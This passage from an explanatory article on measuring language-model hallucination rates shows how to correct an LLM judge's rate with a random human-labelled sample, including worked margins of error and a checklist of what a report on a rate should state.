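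The human labels alone would have given 13.0%. The estimate is lower because the judge flagged a larger share of answers in the sample than in the full collection, which suggests that the sample happened to have a slightly higher rate of hallucinations.

The method makes the estimate more precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the 500 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 1,300 answers to get the same precision. The margin is smaller because the judge and the people disagree on only 19 of the 500 answers, so the adjustment varies little from one sample to another.

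With a less accurate judge, the benefit disappears. If the judge missed 10 of the 65 hallucinations and raised 55 false alarms, the margin would be about 3.1 points, slightly wider than without the judge. The tester can narrow it by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. In this case, a weight of 0.45 would bring the margin down to about 2.4 points.

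Unlike a Rogan-Gladen correction that uses error rates measured on other generators, this method doesn't assume that the judge behaves the same way on every generator. But it requires people to label a new sample for each generator, and probably for each new version. The sample must be random, because a set of answers on which judges disagree, like FaithBench, would give a misleading adjustment.

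Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so at best they estimate the rate that the annotators would have found. If OpenAI's judge does find more genuine errors than people do, adjusting its rate to match the human labels would make it less accurate. The remedy is better labels from people who have enough time, the same web access as the judge and, for specialised subjects, the necessary expertise. A few hundred such labels would be more useful than thousands of hurried ones.

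### What to report with a rate

Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating whether a benchmark measures faithfulness or factual correctness and checking the judge against a small set of human labels that use the same criterion. The examples above suggest a fuller list. A reader needs to know:

- which version of the generator produced the outputs, whether it could search the web, whether its instructions encouraged it to decline, and how the tester chose the prompts
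- what counts as a hallucination, including how the rate treats minor errors, partly correct answers, refusals and claims that the judge could not settle
- what the rate is a share of (claims, responses, attempted questions or something else), with the raw counts
- which model was the judge, with its exact version, prompt and tools
- how many of this generator's outputs people labelled, how well the people agreed with each other, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, not just overall agreement
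- for a claim-by-claim pipeline, whether anyone looked for claims that the extractor missed
- the rate before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the human labels

For a comparison between generators, the judge's error rates should appear separately for each one.

For the imaginary generator in the last example, a report could briefly state that an estimated 11.5% of 10,000 answers to randomly chosen user questions contained at least one false, checkable claim (95% interval 9.7% to 13.3%). It could add that the judge flagged 12.5% of the answers and that, in a random sample of 500 that people labelled, it caught 58 of 65 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 12 of 435 correct answers.
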